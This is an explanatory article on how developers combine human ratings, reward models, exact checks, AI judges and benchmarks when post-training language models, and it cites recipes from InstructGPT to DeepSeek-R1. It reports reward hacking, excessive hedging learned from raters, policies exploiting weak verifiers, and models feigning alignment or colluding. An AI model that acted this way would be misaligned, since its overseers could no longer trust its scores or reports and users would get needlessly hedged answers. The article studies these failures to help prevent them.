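# How AI developers combine human review, automated scoring and benchmarks when they train language models after pretraining

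## The stages of training and the signals used in them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it answers a question or merely continues the text, and whether it declines a dangerous request.

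During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in existing text, so the text itself provides the right answer. Post-training requires another source of judgement. Here, a signal is any source of judgement on a model's outputs that developers use to train, select or approve the model, such as a person comparing two answers, a program running a test, or another language model scoring answers. Every signal is sometimes wrong, so developers use several, expecting one to catch errors that another misses. How well this works depends partly on the stage at which they use each signal.

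### From raw text to a base model

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers also released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a main pretraining run of about 5.5 trillion tokens for the version with 32 billion parameters. The developers removed duplicate documents and repeated higher-quality text more often than the rest. They therefore had to judge quality before post-training began, and at this scale that requires software. Developers differ on what to exclude. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the technical report on a reasoning model announced in June 2026, describes a pretraining corpus with no synthetic text and an effort to remove pages written by other AI systems.

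Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned from a mixture of text by experts and cranks and can continue either. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half its answers. Training on more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the mixture came from that text.

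The next stage, mid-training, is a shorter run of the same next-token prediction on a more specialised mix of data. Olmo 3's mix holds 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) tested the effect of this stage by pretraining models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, blending in specialised data partway through, and then fine-tuning them all by the same procedure. In the largest model, a mix with 20% code cut the final loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, and a mix with 12% mathematics cut the loss on school maths problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Mixes that didn't match the fine-tuning domain had almost no effect, and nor did general instruction data. The instruction result is slightly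 at odds with Olmo 3's choice to include some, but a result at 1 billion parameters may not hold at 32 billion.

Mid-training still involves no judgement of the model's own answers. It can also make later measurements unreliable. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the mix contains the questions of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), later training on spurious rewards can raise the benchmark score as much as training on correct ones.

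### InstructGPT's three steps

Most later training recipes are variations on one from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors to demonstrate good responses. They used small amounts of data for this further training and named the resulting model InstructGPT.

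| Step | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written response to each prompt | 12,725 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 model responses per prompt | 33,207 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example responses. It is usually called instruction tuning when the examples are instructions paired with answers. SFT uses the same mathematics as pretraining, except that developers usually calculate the loss only on the response tokens, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the learning rate at 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. He also says that about ten thousand human-written examples could once produce a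 state-of-the-art model, but that developers now mostly use large synthetic datasets, which they generate with other models and filter.

SFT teaches format and tone quickly. But a demonstration gives the model one acceptable response and no information about similar responses that are bad, and the model learns any mistakes the demonstration contains. Someone also has to be able to write a good answer. Comparing two answers is often easier, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, so developers collect preference data, or records of which of two or more responses a rater preferred. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

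A reward model turns these records into a score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

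Suppose a clear answer scores 2.0 and a rambling one 0.5. Then $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the formula gives a probability of $7.39/(7.39+1.65) \approx 0.82$ that a rater will prefer the clear answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the rater picked the clear answer and 1.70 if the rater picked the rambling one, in which case the update narrows the gap between the two scores.

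Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, because only the difference between scores on the same prompt counts. A 2.0 on one prompt and a 2.0 on another therefore need not mean equal quality. OpenAI chose the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The quality of a reward model is limited by the quality of the choices it is trained on. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the preferences of the raters whose choices it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the model could not learn much more from their choices.

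### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained is called the policy. It writes a complete response to a prompt, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable; OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 rollouts this way without collecting new human labels for them.

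That is the appeal of the method and also its weak point. The reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, and if the policy moves far from them, the scores stop meaning much. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, normally the SFT model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. OpenAI used $\beta = 0.02$, which makes the penalty small. Making a response a thousand times as likely as it was at the start reduces the reward by only $0.02 \times \ln 1000 \approx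 0.14$ points.

One can write down the policy that solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the starting model produces equally often, and let the reward model score one of them 0.1 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula that is nearly a coin toss, with raters choosing the favoured response 52.5% of the time. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.02$, the policy produces it $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5 \approx 148$ times as often as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum, and OpenAI's full objective had a further term. Still, the arithmetic explains why small errors in a reward matter so much. If the 0.1 reflects a true difference in quality, the policy improves. If it reflects a quirk of the raters, the policy acquires the quirk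 at full strength.

Reward hacking is gaining a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Overoptimisation is training so hard against an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises, and Ouyang and colleagues give it as their reason for the KL penalty. Their own model, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, shows a milder problem, which is excessive hedging. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, given the size and density of the cannonball and other factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters favoured hedged answers because their instructions told them to reward humility, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation, but each step is plausible and none requires anyone to have been careless.

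The recipe worked very well by the measure OpenAI cared about, which was raters' preferences. Raters preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the result didn't depend on the model having been trained on its judges' own preferences.

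The gains had a cost. RL made the model worse at several standard tasks, among them reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going alongside RL by adding this term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big], \qquad \gamma = 27.8$$

with eight pretraining examples for every rollout. This reduced the losses on all the affected tests and left raters' preferences about where they were. It did not remove the losses entirely: the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Raising $\beta$ instead did worse, lowering the reward a good deal without ever fully restoring the two reading scores. Staying close to the starting model and keeping its abilities turn out to be different things.

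### Direct preference optimisation

A poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the policy that learns from it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes in introducing a method that does without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

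$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ for the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the starting model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

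Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers don't need to train a separate reward model or generate responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO for summarisation, dialogue and controlling sentiment.

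DPO removes the separate reward model but leaves errors in the preference data. If raters liked hedging, the pairs still favour it. Because the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, nobody scores the new kinds of responses it learns to write during training. This gives it fewer chances to find a loophole, but also leaves new faults uncorrected.

### Exact checks, AI judges and the road to release

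Olmo 3's reasoning model went through SFT, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a score from an exact check, such as a unit test or a known answer. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that the company uses real test suites to grade its model's practice at coding. The objective has the same form as the one above, but the checker replaces the reward model. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeats the published training of the earlier OLMo 2, sets the reward at ten times the checker's score and the KL coefficient at 0.01. This kind of check doesn't favor hedging, and it scores only what it tests, so a program that handles only the tested cases gets full marks.

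Other signals cover what exact checks cannot:

- An AI judge is a language model, prompted or trained to grade responses. It costs far less than a human rater and may share blind spots with the model it grades.
- A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a response. Human raters use them as well as AI judges.
- Benchmarks compare models on the same tasks, and developers consult them at every stage. The Olmo team built a suite of them just to choose pretraining and mid-training data from trials on small models.
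- User feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint, comes from people with real tasks, but only from those who bother to give it, and they may reward what pleases them over what is correct.

Developers have since rearranged these parts considerably. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one.

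Developers run safety tests before release, including red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Microsoft AI did this throughout development and also included safety in the reward, which counts both unsafe answers and needless refusals as defects, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. It then had professional raters compare the model blind with a competitor's on 1,276 tasks, partly to see whether benchmark gains mattered to users. Testing examines a finished or nearly finished model but doesn't change it, so the developer has to act on the results by retraining the model or holding it back. The results also don't cover attacks that no tester tried.

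### Four uses of a signal

Developers can use the same signal to filter data, reward outputs, choose between checkpoints, or approve a release, and a flaw in the signal causes different problems in each use.

Suppose a scorer gives hedged answers 0.1 points more than plain answers of equal quality, and a model hedges half the time. If a developer samples two answers to each prompt and keeps the higher-scoring one for SFT, a plain answer survives only when both samples are plain, so three quarters of the kept answers are hedged. The damage is limited because the filter can only pick from what the model already wrote. If the developer instead uses the scorer as the reward in RL with $\beta = 0.02$, the model hedges more than 99% of the time at the optimum. Using the scorer to choose among ten checkpoints selects the one that hedges most, but doesn't make that checkpoint hedge more. Using it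 to approve a release may let a bad model through, but doesn't change how often the model hedges.

When a scorer is used as a reward, its scores feed back into the model. Each rollout may produce a response that the scorer overrates, and each update makes such a response more likely to recur, so training in effect searches for the scorer's flaws. InstructGPT's training included 256,000 rollouts. Scoring ten checkpoints has no comparable effect, however bad the scorer is.

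For this reason, developers keep some signals out of training so that they can test the result independently. Such a signal is called a held-out check. A gate is a check that a response or a model must pass whatever its other scores. In practice, developers seldom keep these checks fully separate from training. Ouyang and colleagues chose among their SFT models by reward-model score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. That was sensible, but a checkpoint chosen by the reward model can't reveal what the reward model gets wrong. Microsoft AI goes further and lists evaluation suites and safety tests, alongside rewards, as parts of one "hill-climbing machine". A team that retrains a model until it passes a safety test is running the feedback loop by hand. The loop repeats far fewer times than in RL, but the test is no longer independent of training.

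## Theory: when several imperfect signals are safer than one

Random error in a score can mislead a developer even if the scorer has no consistent bias. A response can score highest because it is good or because the scorer happened to overrate it, so a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring response selects for overrating as well as quality. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, take three options that are all worth zero and give each an estimate with a random error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although each estimate is unbiased. With 1,024 such options, the highest would average about 3.25.

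This is one form of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four mechanisms behind it. The selection effect above is the regressional mechanism, which arises wherever score and quality are imperfectly correlated. In the extremal mechanism, optimisation produces responses unlike those for which the correlation held. In the causal mechanism, the score depends on something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.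 In the adversarial mechanism, the policy actively manipulates the score.

The damage depends heavily on how common very large errors are. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), Goodhart's law is weak when errors follow a normal distribution, because very large errors are then extremely rare. When errors follow a power law, large ones are more common, and beyond some point a higher score can go with lower quality. The paper's rule of thumb for such cases is that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can do harm, even if score and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Keeping the best of 1,024 responses is far more selective than that, since it keeps only the top 0.1%.

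*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests combining several measures of the same goal, since averaging them reduces the variance of the error. The size of the reduction depends on whether the measures go wrong on the same responses.

### The variance of an average

Suppose $J$ judges score the same response. A judge here can be a person, a reward model or an AI judge. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error $e_j$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The error of the average score is $\bar e = (e_1 + \dots + e_J)/J$. Expanding its square gives $J$ terms for the judges' own variances and $J(J-1)$ terms for pairs of different judges, which average $\rho s^2$ each:

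$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J s^2 + J(J-1)\rho s^2\Big) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term towards zero, but the second approaches $\rho s^2$ and stays there. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Five judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ count as $5/3 \approx 1.67$ independent judges, and fifty count as $50/25.5 \approx 1.96$. However many judges are added, they never count as more than $1/\rho = 2$. A developer with five such judges would gain more by lowering the correlation than by adding judges, because at $\rho = 0.2$ the five count as 2.78.

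Leslie Kish used this formula in survey sampling in 1965, where it explains why ten people from one neighbourhood reveal less about a country than ten people picked at random. It also fits AI judges fairly well. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.39 between nine judges' errors, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

### How far a search can exploit the average

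The variance describes the error on a typical response, whereas reward hacking concerns the response that wins. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, connect the two. In their setting a model writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Let $v$ be the variance of the average error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance, then the average score overrates the winner, in expectation, by at most

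$$\sqrt{2v \log K}$$

where the logarithm is natural. A rough argument shows where this comes from. The chance that the judges overrate one response by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-t^2/2v}$. Among $K$ responses, the expected number they overrate by that much is at most $K e^{-t^2/2v}$, which drops below one when $t$ passes $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Errors larger than that are therefore unlikely to turn up in the search at all.

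For judges with $s = 1$ and a search over 1,024 responses, the two formulas together give:

| Panel | Variance of the average error | Effective number of judges | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.00 | 1 | 3.72 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Five judges, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.88 |
| Fifty judges, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.51 | 1.96 | 2.66 |

With a single judge, a developer could search 4 responses before reaching the table's bound for five independent judges, and 64 before reaching its bound for five correlated ones. Averaging therefore offsets a good deal of search even when the judges' errors are correlated, but far more when they aren't.

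Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss in true quality. A worse response can outscore a better one only if their errors differ by at least as much as their quality. The highest-scoring response is therefore, in expectation, at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$ worse than the best available one. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't change the choice or this loss.

The bound covers a search among a fixed number of responses. It can extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep the same mean and spread throughout. Afrin and Shihab warn that repeatedly training a policy can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses on which the judges are no longer reliable. RL ordinarily involves such repeated training, so the numbers in the table, which are for choosing the best of several samples, are probably optimistic for RL.

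### Simulations and tests with real judges

Afrin and Shihab checked the bound in 120 simulated settings, with one to eight judges, 2 to 32 responses per prompt, and correlations from 0 to 0.9. They drew true qualities and errors from normal distributions and simulated 50,000 prompts for each combination of panel size and correlation. No average exceeded its bound. The winner's error reached at most 56% of the bound. The loss in quality, which developers care about most, reached at most 12% of the bound, so the bound is loose for that quantity. Because the simulated data met the theory's assumptions, the simulations could check the algebra and the code but not whether real judges behave this way.

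Afrin and Shihab then tested five public reward models from three model families as judges of responses by two small language models, with a separate reward model standing in for true quality. With 32 responses per prompt, going from one judge to four reduced the amount by which the winning response was overrated from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab treat these comparisons as descriptive because they depend on which judges were in each panel.

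A cleaner test used school maths problems, where an exact check showed whether each answer was correct. Afrin and Shihab ran every possible panel of the five judges on the same 32 responses to each problem. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Five more elaborate ways of using the judges, including taking the lowest score and weighting judges by their estimated errors, did not reliably beat the plain average. Even so, the plain average led to a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, though about 37% of them had a correct answer among the 32 responses. The responses came from a very small model that solved only 3% of items, which limits how far the result generalises.

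### Why agreement isn't proof

One might hope to detect a bad score by checking whether the judges disagree. To see what this can catch, split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own, with the parts independent of one another. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

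where disagreement is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean. The shared part $c$ is a common-mode error, meaning an error that several signals make on the same response, so that averaging does not remove it. It doesn't appear in the second formula. Judges who each make large errors of their own disagree a lot, though their average may be accurate. Judges who all overrate long answers can agree perfectly.

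More analysis of the same scores won't reveal an error that all the judges share, either. Suppose five judges each give a response 8 out of 10. The response may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge overrates it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is any statistic that a developer computes from them. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all scores unchanged. Without further assumptions about the errors, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check or an expert's careful verdict. Afrin and Shihab call this evidence an anchor.

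An anchor has errors too. If the developer estimates each judge's error by subtracting the anchor's score, the anchor's own error enters every estimate and looks like a common-mode error. The developer can correct for this by using two anchors with independent errors, measuring the judges' errors against each anchor separately, and calculating the covariance between the two sets of measurements, in which the anchors' errors cancel. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the true variance of the average error was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one noisy anchor and 0.623 with two anchors.

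However, independence is hard to secure. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the anchor's builders share the judges' biases, an analysis that assumes a clean anchor gives wrong results without warning. The paper offers an estimator for this overlap, but every real panel tested failed the preliminary test of the estimator's assumptions.

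Even two good anchors may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that uses them and tested it on the maths problems with 80 pairs of responses. It gave no useful limit in any of 855 settings, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Gates in series

In an average, a high score from one judge can make up for a low score from another. Gates don't allow this, since a response or a model must pass each of them. They are one form of what engineers call defence in depth, which means installing several protections so that safety survives the failure of one. AI developers also use the term. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says they layer safeguards because each technique has limitations.

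Several imperfect checks can be safer than one because a fault has to get past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. By the same formula, three independent checks that each miss 10% of faults together miss $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$. If all three miss the same faults, the second and third checks add nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

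Real checks presumably fall somewhere between missing faults independently and all missing the same ones, and even a small shared blind spot can push the combined miss rate far above the product of the individual rates. Suppose none of the three checks can detect 2% of faults, and each misses some of the rest independently, so that each misses 10% overall. All three then miss 2.05% of faults, about twenty times the 0.1% expected if their misses were fully independent. The correlation between any two checks' misses is still only 0.18, so a low correlation between pairs of checks is weak evidence that all of them won't miss the same fault.

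Extra checks also reject more acceptable responses. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of acceptable responses and their errors are independent, together they reject $1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%$. If they all reject the same responses, the total stays at 5%. Before a release, false alarms take up staff time. In RL they can also remove the learning signal, because an update needs some rollouts to score better than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a run that rewarded only the final outcome, in which 137 of 150 training steps supplied no learning signal.

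Defence in depth is usually illustrated with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in Reason's account open and close at random, and the model draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. This suits medical accidents, for which Reason's model became popular, better than it suits RL, because training in effect searches for outputs that every check misses. The product of miss rates is therefore a better guide to checks that are kept out of training.

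Software engineers learned some time ago not to assume that programs fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the hard parts. The paper also cites a recent study of twelve language models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

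### Dung and Mai's analysis of shared failures

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the main techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. It begins with a hypothetical set of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if the failures always coincide.

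They then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- Developers won't accept the loss of performance or the expense that the technique involves.
- AI capabilities become extreme or rise in sudden jumps.
- A model starts early in training to feign agreement with its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, such as fine-tuning on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
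- Judging a task is about as hard as doing it.
- The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

Their summary table sets these against seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback | A reward model learns from human preferences | 5 | 0 |
| RL from AI feedback | An AI judge applies written principles | 6 | 0 |
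| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits a task among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the result | 2 | 0 |
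| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |

All five conditions that apply to human feedback also apply to AI feedback and to weak-to-strong generalisation. On this analysis, a developer who adds an AI judge to human raters gains no protection against them. Debate and representation engineering together leave only dangerous generalisation clearly uncovered, but Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art language model. The table shows few weaknesses for iterated amplification and Scientist AI, but one is that developers are unlikely to accept their cost.

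Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it should carry little weight as a measurement. The entries are their own judgements from reading the literature. A condition counts if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so a 2% chance and a 90% chance are counted the same. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same responses, and the multiplication rule depends on whether they fail on the same responses. Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that many techniques might share, so some overlap was bound to appear. Their table and text disagree in places, for example on whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Still, their reason for expecting overlap among the three feedback techniques is sound. All three act on the same kind of pretrained model and rely on someone being able to recognise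 a good answer.

### When another signal makes things worse

The formula for the variance assumes that the judges are equally good. When they aren't, the average can be less accurate than the best judge alone. For example, averaging a check that makes no errors equally with a judge whose error variance is 1 gives a score with an error variance of 0.25, and the bound for 1,024 responses rises from 0 to 1.86. If two signals have independent errors and equal weights, their average beats the better one only when the worse one has less than three times its variance. A developer who knew the variances could choose better weights, but the variances are likely to change as training changes the responses.

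*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) combined a reward model's scores with a rule-based check in a weighted sum. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the check, the trained models scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on tasks with checkable answers. None of the three weights solved the problem that an error in one part of a weighted sum can outweigh a correct signal in the other. Confining the reward model's scores within limits set by the check worked better.

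Each added reward also gives the policy another thing to exploit. If each of five scorers independently has a 10% chance of containing a loophole that the policy can find, the chance that at least one does is 41%. One loophole can be enough to exploit an average of the scores. Suppose a strange response gains 10 points from one scorer and loses 1 point with each of the other four. Its average still rises by 1.2, and RL makes the response more common. Averaging therefore helps much less against one very large error than against many small independent ones.

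The danger is greater still if any one of several checks can grant the reward. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults, independently, would then let through $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ of them. Developers still have a good reason to add a more lenient check, since a rigid one may reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that adding an off-the-shelf language model to a rule-based check improved RL in mathematics. It also describes a verifier trained for the purpose, whose precision had risen from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62 in advance tests on fixed examples. Despite this improvement, the reward from this verifier surged in long training without a matching gain in real performance.

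When an exact check covers the whole task, there is a strong case for using it alone, because adding a fallible judge could hardly make the reward more accurate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that 150 steps of training on an exact reward raised the average score on new problems from 0.731 to 0.871. Three of four deliberately weakened versions of the check led to failures that did not show in the training score.

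Few tasks have a check that complete, though. Unit tests don't measure whether code is readable or whether an explanation is honest, and if nothing else scores these qualities, training won't reward the policy for preserving them. A developer can keep the exact check as a gate and use fallible signals only to rank the answers that pass, so that a high score for style can't make up for a wrong answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding and multiplying a correctness score and a score from a model trained to tell human solutions from the policy's. Multiplying works much like a gate, because a zero for correctness makes the whole reward zero. On one programming task, hacks were easy to learn and usually passed the correctness check. The trained model could spot them, but a hacked solution still earned a positive reward when the scores were added, and multiplying performed much better.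 On bug fixing, the choice made little difference, because even adding the scores encouraged small edits like those people make.

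## Published training recipes: which signals developers use, and where

Developers who release a model's weights usually publish a technical report on how they trained it. These reports are the best public record of which signals developers use and at which stage. But they are partly promotional, and the developer decides what to leave out.

### Llama 2, Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Like InstructGPT, Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained with a reward learned from human preferences, but Meta used two reward models instead of one. Meta trained one on raters' choices of the more helpful response and the other on their choices of the safer one, because the two goals can conflict. For example, clear instructions for making a weapon may be helpful but unsafe. Meta used the models' scores to pick responses for further SFT and later as the reward in RL.

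For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta stopped using reward model scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In each of six post-training rounds, it collected new human preferences, trained a reward model on them, sampled several responses per prompt (typically 10 to 30) and kept the highest-scoring one for SFT. It then ran DPO on the preference pairs. The reward model therefore only filtered data, which limits the harm its errors can do. Meta, however, said it chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less compute and gave better results, especially at following instructions.

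The Allen Institute for AI added exact checks in Tülu 3, also in 2024. After SFT and DPO, it used RL to reward the model for solving maths problems correctly and for following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The team also divided its benchmarks into a development set, which guided its choices, and an unseen set, which it ran only after the recipe was final. The institute's next model also used Tülu 3's evaluation categories. However, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this model needed much higher learning rates than Tülu 3, so a recipe's stages may suit another base model even when its settings don't.

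### DeepSeek-R1 and the case for one exact signal

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the strongest case for relying on exact checks in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL, without demonstrations or preference data. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. In the simplest version, each response's reward minus the group's average determines the update. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The correct responses get +0.75 and the others −0.25.

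DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long reinforcement learning runs, and because retraining them to counter this would take more compute and complicate the process. With this approach, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between Chinese and English, which the reward did not discourage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that the mixing came from a pretraining corpus mostly in those two languages. The same corpus makes R1-Zero weaker evidence that an exact signal is enough alone. It contained a lot of mathematics and code, probably including many worked solutions, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model had therefore learned what good reasoning looks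 like before RL, which may partly have brought out existing skills.

For the full R1, DeepSeek added other signals around the exact check:

1. It ran SFT on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
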